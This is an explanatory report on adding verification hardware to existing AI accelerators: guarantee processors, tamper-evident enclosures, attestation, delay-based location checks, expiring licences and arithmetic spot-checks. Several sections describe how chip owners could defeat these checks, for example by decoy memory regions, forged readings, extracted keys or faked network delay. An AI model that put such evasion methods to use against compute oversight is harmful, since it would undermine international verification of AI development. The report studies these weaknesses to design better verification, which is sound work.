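# Retrofitting existing AI chips for verification: interlock modules, external monitors and tamper-resistant enclosures

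## AI servers, their parts and what a verification device must show

Retrofitting AI chips for verification means adding hardware to accelerators already in data centres so that an outside party can check how their owner uses them. An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, together with its attached memory. Examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The added hardware may be a small processor that monitors the accelerator's traffic, a power sensor, a recorder on a network cable or a sealed case around the whole server. None of these changes the die, the piece of silicon that carries the accelerator's circuits. The proposals come from research on how states could make agreements on AI development and trust each other to keep them.

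An international agreement on AI might cap the computing that goes into a single model, or require safety tests before a training run passes some size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states will hesitate to restrain their own AI industries without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same. Letting inspectors read the code and logs could provide that assurance, but it would also show rivals the methods that make a model good. A neutral inspectorate could read everything and publish only a verdict. A cloud provider might do this within one country, but it is hard to find or create a body that all the great powers would trust with so much access. The paper proposes using hardware instead. Its design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure.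 The processor observes an accelerator's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. The enclosure is a physical barrier that reveals tampering or reacts to it. The details of the work stay inside the enclosure, and only the signed result has to leave.

### Inside an NVL72 rack

Nvidia's NVL72 is a server that fills a rack and joins 72 GPUs into what software can treat as one large accelerator. Its GB200 version uses Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU is a package with two compute dies and, beside them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with intermediate results. Based on the rack totals in Nvidia's *DGX GB200* specifications, each GPU has up to 186 gigabytes of HBM and can move data in and out of it at 8 terabytes a second.

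Two GPUs share a board with one Grace CPU, the host processor that runs the operating system and sends the GPUs their work. A compute tray, a flat drawer that slides into the rack, holds two of these boards. *Hardware*, Nvidia's guide to the DGX GB200 rack, lists 18 compute trays, nine switch trays, and shelves of power supplies that feed the rack at about 50 volts through a shared metal bar.

Two networks connect the GPUs. The scale-up network, which Nvidia calls NVLink, runs over copper from the back of each compute tray to the switch trays and carries 900 gigabytes a second each way between a GPU and the rest of the rack. The scale-out network connects the rack to others in the data centre through network interface controllers (NICs). Each tray has four NICs, and each NIC can carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second each way. A GPU can therefore exchange data about 18 times as fast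 with GPUs in its own rack as with those elsewhere. A training run that spans many racks has to send traffic through the NICs, where a verification device can observe it, but NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs of one rack does not pass through them.

The NICs are also getting faster. Nvidia says each GPU in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 has 1.6 terabits a second of scale-out bandwidth, four times the GB200 figure. A device on that path has to handle traffic at that rate.

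Each tray also holds a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets staff monitor and control the hardware over a separate, slow network, even when the main processors are off. BlueField-3 cards handle storage and general network traffic. Liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs through metal cold plates, while fans push air over the NICs and drives. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which leaves as heat, so a sealed tray or rack must still let coolant and air through.

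### Where a new part can go

Nobody opens the GPU package in the field, so the dies and HBM inside it are inaccessible. The parts around the package are easier to replace, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers them one by one.

They favour the NIC because it sits on the main path for data between racks, already contains programmable processors and encryption hardware, and is a part that customers already swap. Amazon, for example, puts its own network cards into its NVL72 systems. According to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*, the NIC chips in the later GB300 version of the rack sit on two small plug-in boards in each tray, separate from the GPUs.

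PCIe slots, the standard sockets for expansion cards and drives, could also give a verification device access to the server. HPE, which sells its own version of the GB200 rack, fits a BlueField-3 card in the main slot of each tray and lets the buyer choose an ordinary NIC instead. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a verification card in a spare slot could read the HBM by direct memory access, in which a device copies memory without going through the CPU. Nvidia supports such reads by other companies' devices. However, a skilled operator might alter the data in one of the several components it passes through on its way to the card. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which encrypts work on the GPU, also currently blocks these reads.

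In many servers, the management controller is also a plug-in module, built to an industry standard called DC-SCM (Datacenter Secure Control Module). The NVL72 uses a slightly smaller module with the same electrical connections. A verifier's version would have easy access to measurements such as power use, and a fault in it would be less likely to slow the GPUs. But the main flow of data does not pass through the module, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

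Some equipment can stay outside the tray, such as power sensors on the supply and recorders on the network cables. Engineers can also build an enclosure around a chip, a board, a tray or a whole rack. A device's position determines whether it can measure the contents of memory, the instructions that reach the accelerator, network traffic, the chip's own performance counters or power draw. Petrie and Aarne favour combining several of these measurements, because a cheat would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

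### Proving past use and controlling future use

Verification gives evidence of what an accelerator has done, while enforcement prevents it from doing something in future. The same guarantee processor can do either, but the enclosure must meet very different requirements for each.

Petrie and colleagues describe a system of signed receipts for checking that training stays under a cap on total floating-point operations (FLOP). Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and attaches a signed count when the result moves to another accelerator. When several accelerators have contributed to a set of weights, a guarantee processor adds up their receipts, checks the sum against the cap and issues a new receipt that records only that the total was below it. In practice the counts must be more detailed, or the system would count some operations twice.

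Proving that something did *not* happen takes more evidence. To show that it has run no training above the cap, a developer has to produce receipts for every job on its accelerators, and the jobs must add up to the full capacity of the data centre, because any gap could hide a secret run. The receipts also cover only the chips that the verifier knows about, which is why *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls for a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres alongside the devices.

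All of this depends on attestation, a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it runs, made with a key held in its hardware. An operator who extracts the key can forge receipts. For verification, it is enough for the enclosure to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a lasting sign for an inspector to find, even if the enclosure does not stop the extraction when it happens. The operator knows beforehand that a verifier who finds a broken seal will distrust the device's receipts.

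Enforcement cannot rely on later inspections. A guarantee processor might refuse to run a large job without a licence, or block the accelerator unless the owner installs an approved update every three months, but this works only while the processor controls the chip. If the owner cuts the processor out, the accelerator is unrestricted from that moment, and an inspector who finds the broken seal a month later is too late to prevent the violation. The enclosure therefore has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it must detect the attack as it happens and erase the keys or permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker gets through. This requires sensors that work at all times, probably a battery, and a destruction mechanism that does not go off by accident.

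The protection a device needs depends on who is attacking it. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Petrie and Aarne's example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. An overt adversary breaks the rules openly, like a state that abandons a treaty and has thousands of engineers remove the devices from its accelerators. Verification has to deal only with covert adversaries, because open violations are already known, but enforcement has to withstand both kinds.

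A covert adversary can still be formidable. A company would limit the scheme to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, but a state could assign hundreds of specialists and might have planted a weakness in the devices while helping to design them. The verifier's main advantage is that a cheat must compromise a great many accelerators to train a large model in secret, and each one adds to the risk that a random inspection finds a damaged seal. Tamper evidence gives much weaker protection against theft of a model's weights, which may require compromising only one device.

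Neither kind of device can detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of accelerators that search software for security flaws, where the computation is the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Four ways to change an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne sort the possible modifications into four groups.

- Software: a program on the host CPU records what the accelerators run, and security features in the processors sign the record. This is the quickest to deploy, but nothing stops the operator from running other software without the checks.
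- Firmware: the manufacturer changes the low-level code inside the accelerator or the components round it. Many chips accept only code that carries the manufacturer's signature, which makes this harder to bypass than software, though physical attacks on the signature check exist. The manufacturer has to cooperate.
- Retrofit: a third party builds the guarantee processor and the enclosure separately and adds them to finished accelerators. This depends less on the chip's designer and suits chips already in service. An attacker may find an added part easier to separate from the accelerator, and the parts need a guarded supply chain of their own.
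- Redesigned die or board: the designer builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator itself. Access to data and resistance to tampering are best here, but the work takes years and does nothing for existing chips.

### The origin of flexHEG

The original concept is David "davidad" Dalrymple's. He was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, when a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set it out in August 2024. The memo, which lists no authors, contains two requirements. There must be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without leaving the chip permanently inoperable, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. The suggested means of self-destruction include nanothermite, a fast-burning powder, with a circuit that would set it off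 if the power failed. The memo set a goal of working prototypes by the end of 2025. It also suggested that checks on the chip itself might remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Nora Ammann and Dalrymple of ARIA developed the idea in an interim report dated 23 August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They called the component later named the guarantee processor a "secure processor", and in their design the enclosure always permanently disables the accelerator when it detects an attack. A project under way at the time aimed to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it the price of the AI chip. The proof of concept was a starting point for other researchers and was not meant to meet the full security requirements.

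ARIA then commissioned the three reports of April 2025. All four authors wrote the overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the volumes on technical options and international security. By then they had loosened the definition, so that automatic enforcement of a shared ruleset was one configuration among several and destroying the chip was optional. In an appendix to the overview they explain that the first vision looked technically and politically out of reach, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties are hard to define precisely enough for automatic checks. Governments might also see a binding international ruleset as a breach of their sovereignty. Above all, a system with no inspections would need almost flawless devices, and nobody could justify that much trust in hardware without a record of real use. They concluded that early versions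 would probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore the registry of owners and locations that the memo's proposal was meant to avoid.

The change matters for retrofits. A replacement NIC behind a tamper-evident seal would have failed the memo's first requirement, but under the 2025 definition it can be used for verification as long as someone inspects the seal.

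## Checks that software and firmware can add to chips already in use

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already contain security features that can identify a chip, confirm which firmware it runs and, with some added software, show roughly where it is. Using these features takes no new parts, so a hardware retrofit is worth its cost only if it can show something they cannot or is harder for the chip's owner to defeat.

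### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

Secure boot ensures that the firmware a chip loads when it starts comes from the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can only check signatures, not create them. In Nvidia's H100 GPU, a separate security component checks the firmware before the GPU can start from it, and the GPU does not start if anyone has altered the code (Nvidia's product brief, quoted in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*).

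An old release with a known flaw would still pass a signature check, because its signature is genuine. With rollback protection, the chip keeps a counter that can only go up and refuses any release with a version number below it. This works only after the chip's owner has installed the newer release and raised the counter. Until then, an attacker can keep using the flawed release.

Each GPU also holds its own private key, which attestation relies on. In the version Nvidia described in May 2026, a program on the server asks the GPU for measurements, which are short codes computed from its firmware and settings. The GPU signs them, and the program sends them over an encrypted connection to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with a file of expected values, which Nvidia produces whenever it builds a firmware release, and returns a pass or a fail.

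Passing an attestation check is evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware answered the request, but it doesn't show what the GPU was computing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its work, and that anyone with enough control over the server can reset or forge the GPU's usage counters.

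Attestation is still useful against cruder fraud. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme left non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers for inspectors to find. Such replicas would fail attestation because they have no key to sign with. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming with attestation from a chip that is switched on.

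Confidential computing builds on attestation to protect a customer's work from whoever runs the server. The customer's software attests the GPU, then opens an encrypted connection to it, so the server's operator sees only encrypted data passing to and from the chip. A verifier might use confidential computing to protect a program that records the GPU's work. But the operator could run other jobs outside that program, and Monfared and colleagues point out that confidential computing does not guarantee any accounting of the resources used.

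Cloud customers worry that an operator might tamper with software, but a verifier has to worry about an owner who can take the machine apart in private. Nvidia says its confidential computing is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, and researchers have already broken the protection in practice at low cost.

All these checks also ultimately depend on keys that Nvidia controls. That suits a US export rule, but another state joining an agreement would have to accept a US company's assurance that the signed firmware is sound. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips.

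### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning signals are too weak to reach servers inside a data centre and are easy to fake. The main alternative uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its hardware key and returns, and the landmark times the exchange.

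Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark receives a chip's signed reply 10 ms after sending a request, the signal has spent at most 5 ms going each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables bend, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so someone using radio to cheat the check could raise the limit to 1,500 km. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 km north of Kuala Lumpur at its nearest point, so a chip that sends a signed reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 ms can't be in mainland China, even if the signal travelled by radio.

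A fast reply shows that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply alone does not show that it is far away, because congestion can also delay a nearby chip's reply. The time limit is much tighter near a border. If the data centre is 100 km from the border, the whole exchange must take less than a millisecond, and the landmark has to be close by.

Proposals therefore use many landmarks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that 100 to 500 servers would be enough and would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for all of them. It estimated that the firmware work would cost under $1 million. A rudimentary version has worked on H100s, with ordinary Google cloud servers as the landmarks.

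Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to defeat location checks based on network delay. An owner can hide a chip's position by routing its traffic on a detour, which adds delay. That helps only if the rules tolerate a missing proof of location, so they recommend a registry that ties each chip to a declared site. An owner can also lease private fibre that is faster than normal internet routes. This would fool a verifier who converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, though it cannot beat the physical limit on signal speed. An attacker who takes over a landmark can invent the measurements. An owner who extracts a chip's key can leave a decoy to answer in its place while the real chip moves elsewhere.

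The method also cannot track a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Much of the known smuggling happens in transit, through shell companies that import GPUs legally and re-export them under new labels. A diverted chip that never responds looks the same as one sitting in a warehouse, unless someone knows when it should have come online.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported advanced chips, without prescribing the technique. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it was still before Congress in early December. Industry groups had objected in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were burdensome and asked for a review of technical feasibility first.

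### Fleet Intelligence in December 2026

Nvidia meanwhile built its own monitoring service, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping large numbers of GPUs healthy. It said at the time that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

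The customer installs a small open-source program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware errors and the condition of the NVLink and network connections, and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud. It cannot change any settings. It also runs the attestation check once a day or on demand, but Nvidia offers this only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets only the health monitoring. Intel lists the H100 among the GPUs that its own attestation service supports, so many older chips already have the hardware needed for attestation, even though Nvidia's service does not offer it for them.

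In November 2026 Nvidia began to use the tool against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in the region now had to enrol for official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

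CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that, according to Nvidia, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, enough to fill about 1,400 NVL72 racks. Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone, so the tool covers only a small share of the chips in use.

It is unclear how the audits will establish location. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, following a Reuters report from December 2025, describes a feature that infers position from network delays to Nvidia's servers. But the "compute zone" that groups servers on the dashboard is an optional label set when the agent is enrolled, according to Nvidia's documentation, so a customer could enter anything. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has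 not given a starting date or the exact method for checking location. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*, Nvidia has not announced any penalty for refusing either.

The weakest point is that the customer installs the agent and controls the server it runs on, so the customer could tamper with its readings or leave some servers out. Signed attestation limits tampering but has no effect on servers that never enrol. Nvidia still plans to visit sites after delivery, but those visits also depend on the customer's cooperation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had put the Singapore-based provider Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some shipment inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*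 (2026). Huang conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

### Licences that run out

Fleet Intelligence only observes, but Petrie's paper describes a firmware update that would let a regulator stop a chip from working. The update uses offline licensing, a mechanism that Aarne, Kulp and their colleagues had proposed earlier. The chip needs no connection to the regulator. Its owner obtains a small signed file called a licence and loads it onto the chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.

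1. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its permanent memory. It checks the regulator's signature, compares the identity number with its own and confirms that the licence's serial number is higher than any it has used before.
2. If no licence qualifies, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If one does, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
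4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 running at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. A regulator could therefore shut down a stolen or smuggled chip within days by issuing no more licences for it.

Keeping a reliable record of which licences the chip has used is the hard part. If the owner can restore the memory to an earlier state, they can reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording each use with eFuses, tiny fuses on the chip that can be burnt once and never reset, but perhaps only tens or hundreds are free. With 100 fuses, one burnt per licence, and a service life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Longer licences would make the regulator slower to react, and the owner loses any unused time whenever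 the chip powers down. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new random request each time it starts, and work only after receiving a reply.

Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that deployment could follow within a year. He estimated that a version with the protection built into new hardware would take two to four years. He compared licensing with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, and expected licensing to be simpler because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it is doing. He based his estimates on public documents and did not have access to the H100's design.

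For chips already sold, the obstacle is getting owners to install the update. A law could require it, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Neither would put much pressure on someone who bought smuggled chips and never intends to deal with the manufacturer again. An owner who does install the update could still physically tamper with the meter or the halting mechanism. Petrie accepts this but argues that such delicate work would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

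### Identifying a chip without its key

If the stored key is the weak point, a verifier could try to recognise the chip by its manufacturing flaws, which differ from one GPU to another. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a program that turns these differences into a fingerprint. Happel works at TamperSec, a hardware-security company. The program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they get there, which varies between GPUs. The verifier supplies a number, the seed, that changes the delays and the choice of competing threads. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot simply reuse an old answer.

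The experiment used 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times per GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Eight runs per GPU and seed served as the reference, and the other two tested whether the closest match belonged to the right GPU. It did in 98.8% of cases. Running the program twice and keeping the better match raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. The test was small compared with the thousands of chips a verifier would have to tell apart, and it did not cover ageing, transport or changes in temperature.

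Timing is a bigger problem, because one run takes about 2.9 seconds and the location check allows only milliseconds. An owner who overclocked the GPU, or rewrote the program to run 1% faster, would gain 29 ms, enough for the chip to be up to 2,900 km further away than it appears. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger and add that nobody has yet shown that simulating a chip's answers would take an attacker too long.

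The fingerprints would be recorded before sale, but chips now in data centres were sold without this step. A verifier could still fingerprint them later, but would first need another way to confirm each chip's identity, such as an inspector's visit. At eight reference runs per seed, preparing enough seeds for one challenge a day over five years would also occupy each GPU for about 12 hours.

Monfared and colleagues also avoid using keys, but they measure how busy a GPU is. The verifier sends a puzzle built from fresh random numbers and times the answer. One type of puzzle uses matrix multiplication, which makes up over 90% of a language model's arithmetic, so a GPU already running a model should answer late. Another tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory, because reading it from elsewhere takes longer. They present the results as statistical signs of use and do not claim that the tests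 would withstand a determined cheater. The puzzles use considerable power and some of the computing capacity they measure, so frequent checks would take time from the owner's legitimate work.

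## Co-processors plugged into existing servers

Nvidia's attestation and monitoring depend on Nvidia's keys and on software that the operator installs. A separate guarantee processor plugged into the server has its own keys and runs its own code. It is also much smaller and simpler than a GPU, so its designers can publish the whole design for rival states to examine without revealing an accelerator maker's trade secrets. Davidad (Dalrymple) said in his talk *flexHEG* that a separate chip was also a practical choice, because the original plan was to demonstrate the idea on a current Nvidia processor. The same circuits could share the main die in a later accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that checks made from outside the chip might cover accelerators with no security features of their own, but leaves open whether they can cover every case.

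### What goes in and what comes out

To check a training run against a cap on operations, the guarantee processor may use samples of the HBM, network traffic, power readings or the kernels, which are the small programs that the host CPU sends to the GPU. If the run complied, the processor signs a short certificate. The certificate has to state the version of the rules in force and identify the model it covers, for instance by a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The developer decides who sees the certificate.

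The comparison is the hard part, and Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do it. The simplest is to keep evidence for a human auditor. The processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. Later the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next, and the auditor checks the snapshots against the hashes. The audit exposes much of what the developer wants to keep secret and could take skilled engineers a long time.

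A program on the processor could instead classify jobs by their general patterns, such as memory use and communication between accelerators. Developers would not have to change anything, but the program would flag some legitimate jobs, and a developer might not want to reveal a flagged job to show that it was legitimate. An operator who knew how the classifier worked could also adjust a forbidden job until it passed. A covert adversary would still risk being caught, because the verifier could later run a better classifier on the old logs.

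A stricter scheme would let developers use the accelerator only through an approved software library that cannot express forbidden jobs. This would be harder to evade, but developers would have to rewrite their code to fit the library. Petrie and Aarne think ambitious research should concentrate on another approach, in which the developer declares every operation and the processor checks the declarations.

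Any of these methods needs a processor with a good random number generator, because an operator who can predict which results it will check can falsify the others. The processor also needs a clock that the operator can't reset and enough storage for months of logs. It has to resist voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply as the chip checks a signature so that a bad signature passes. Its signing circuits must not leak the key through their timing or power use. It should accept new rules only when the agreed parties have signed them. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1–2% cost increase would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support.

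### Three places to attach it

A card in a spare PCIe slot is probably the easiest option to install. Each compute tray in an NVL72 has eight slots for drives, and operators may not fill them all. The card can read the HBM if Nvidia's driver allows it, but no traffic passes through it, so it receives only the data it requests and cannot stop a job. The operator has to give up a slot, and Nvidia has to keep supporting memory access by other companies' devices. The effect on performance should be small because the GPU does not wait for the card.

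A replacement management module has an even smaller effect on performance. It connects through PCIe, so it might be able to read the HBM as well as the board's power use. But power and temperature readings usually reach such modules over simple, unencrypted wiring, where an operator could substitute false values. A module that relied on these readings could check roughly how heavily the accelerators had been used, but not what they had computed. The data centre's owner or the server maker would have to accept a new module and adapt their management software to it.

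A replacement NIC can monitor the traffic between racks and hold it back until the rules allow it. To hide traffic from the NIC, the operator would have to find another way out of the server, which the secure enclosure is meant to prevent. The NIC is the most disruptive of the three to replace. Large cloud companies already have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly to replace. A NIC that adds delay can also slow every accelerator in a job, because accelerators often have to wait for each other's results. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published work on the performance cost of passing all of a chip's input and output through a guarantee processor.

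Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC, but they suggest a less disruptive component if data centre owners offer little help. For work inside a single rack, the NIC has to read the HBM as a PCIe card would, because the traffic bypasses the NIC.

### Reading the accelerator's memory

For direct memory access, software on the host asks Nvidia's driver to make part of the GPU's memory available to another device. The driver gives that device the addresses, and the device requests the data over PCIe. Reading HBM this way could show which weights and intermediate results the GPU is holding, and comparing two snapshots could show how the weights changed.

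The operator controls much of this route. A modified driver could give the card the addresses of a decoy region while the real job used the rest of the memory. Someone with physical access could also insert a device between the card and the GPU that answers read requests with invented data. The card could not detect this, because the GPU does not sign the data it returns.

Inventing the data is harder if the card also checks the arithmetic. The decoy must contain correct results for the job the operator claims to be running, and the operator doesn't know which results the card will check. So the operator has to run the claimed job somewhere, perhaps on undeclared chips, or replay the memory of an earlier job. A NIC that records real traffic would make replay harder, because the memory would have to agree with data that other servers had just sent. Petrie and Aarne leave open how much protection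 this gives. They ask whether designers can make the attacker's work grow with each operation, so that a single modification to the read path would not defeat all the checks.

The other obstacle is Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which blocked such reads in April 2025. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of how the mode works, presents evidence that SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU, sets up the protected region of memory. An outside company therefore cannot open that region to its own card without Nvidia's help. An operator could switch the mode off, but would lose the protection it gives the model and its data.

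Petrie and Aarne expect that Nvidia may have to relax the restriction anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across many servers. Since then, according to Super Protocol (2026), a company that works with confidential computing, servers with eight Blackwell GPUs have begun to support the mode across all eight, and in October 2026 Nvidia announced a version for existing Grace Blackwell systems. Neither change necessarily gives a verifier's card access to protected memory.

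### Rechecking a sample of the arithmetic

A guarantee processor that can read the inputs and output of an accelerator's operation can repeat part of the operation and compare the results. This check doesn't depend on the accelerator's design being trustworthy, and the guarantee processor needs only a small fraction of the accelerator's speed.

Petrie and Aarne's example uses the streaming multiprocessor (SM), the unit Nvidia repeats across a GPU to do its arithmetic. They count 192 SMs on a Blackwell chip, although some Blackwell products have fewer. If a kernel spreads its work evenly, each SM does 1/192 of it, or about 0.5%. A guarantee processor with 1/192 of the GPU's computing power can therefore recompute one SM's share of each kernel in the time the GPU takes to run the kernel. It picks a different share at random each time.

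Suppose the operator has falsified a fraction f of all the shares. One random check finds a correct share with probability 1 − f and misses the fraud. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false result is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second. The times below are for a single accelerator at that rate, with one check per kernel.

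| Fraction falsified (f) | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time at ten checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 30 seconds |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 50 minutes |

For small f, about 3/f checks are needed. The operator gains nothing by concentrating the false results in a few kernels, because the chance of missing them all is the product of each kernel's (1 − f), and for a given average f this product is largest when f is the same in every kernel. A single false share in the whole run has only a 1 in 192 chance of being checked by the processor, so the method is much better at catching a large secret job than one altered result.

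The co-processor must choose which part of the computation to check only after the accelerator's answer is fixed. Otherwise, the operator could compute that part correctly and invent the rest. The co-processor also has to read the inputs before the accelerator overwrites them, which could interfere with normal training because developers overlap computation and communication to save time.

Moving the data may be harder than doing the arithmetic. At the HBM's full speed of 8 terabytes a second, one SM's share is about 42 gigabytes a second. That hardly affects the HBM, but a typical drive slot has four PCIe lanes and carries only about 16 gigabytes a second at PCIe 5.0 speed. A card in such a slot might have to check fewer results, which would slow detection.

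Rounding causes another problem. GPUs do most AI arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The co-processor must either repeat the GPU's exact order or accept small differences, and an operator might hide changes within that tolerance.

Matrix multiplication can be checked with less computation. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which concerns computing on encrypted or divided data, describes a protected module that checks a GPU's matrix products using Freivalds' check. The GPU returns C as the product of matrices A and B. The module freezes C, then draws a secret random vector v and tests whether Cv equals A(Bv). For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test about 50 million, roughly 1,400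 times fewer. The test also covers the whole result, whereas recomputing one SM's share covers only 1/192 of it.

The paper's version uses a finite field, which is whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, and each additional random vector multiplies that bound by 1/p. With floating-point numbers, the two sides differ slightly even when the GPU has computed correctly, so the verifier loses that exact guarantee. The module must also read all three matrices in full, which adds load to the PCIe link.

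Recomputation only shows that the declared operations gave the declared results. As with receipts for a compute cap, the declared work must also account for all the accelerator's capacity, because a secret job could run on any that is left over.

### Declaring the whole computation

A compute graph records each operation in a job and the data it used and produced. The developer, or software acting for the developer, declares operations such as "multiply these two blocks of memory and store the result here" or "send this block to that accelerator". The guarantee processor checks individual operations by recomputing them, and it can use the graph to determine facts about the whole job, such as how many operations contributed to a set of weights or whether the job was training a model. These facts can't be determined from a single accelerator's work, which may look like ordinary matrix multiplication.

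With a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole computation graph before the job starts, so the processor can reject a forbidden job before it runs. This works for a fixed calculation, such as running a standard model for a set number of steps, but not when the data determines which operations run, as in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network. With a dynamic declaration, the software declares each operation as it happens. The log then contains only the operations that ran, and the processor does not have to predict which branch a program will take. However, the processor may not detect a violation until some of the work is done.

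Dalrymple describes two ways to extend this to a cluster. Each piece of data could carry a history of the computations that produced it, much like the receipts for a compute cap. Alternatively, the secure processors could approve the graph for the whole cluster in advance, and each would then check that its own accelerator was running the correct part of it.

If the verifier trusts the accelerator to carry out its instructions, the co-processor could inspect the kernels instead of rechecking the arithmetic. But an attacker may be able to divert a program after it has started, which a check of its code beforehand would miss. *WarpGuard* (2026) studies how to attest the path a program takes as it runs across a CPU and GPU.

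Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing one kernel takes about a kilobyte. At ten kernels a second, each accelerator produces 10 kilobytes of log a second, or about 78 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits easily on one ordinary drive. But a training run on 100,000 accelerators produces a gigabyte a second, or 86 terabytes a day, and a run on a million produces 10 gigabytes a second. Every guarantee processor would have to receive and store the whole run's log to hold a complete copy of the graph.

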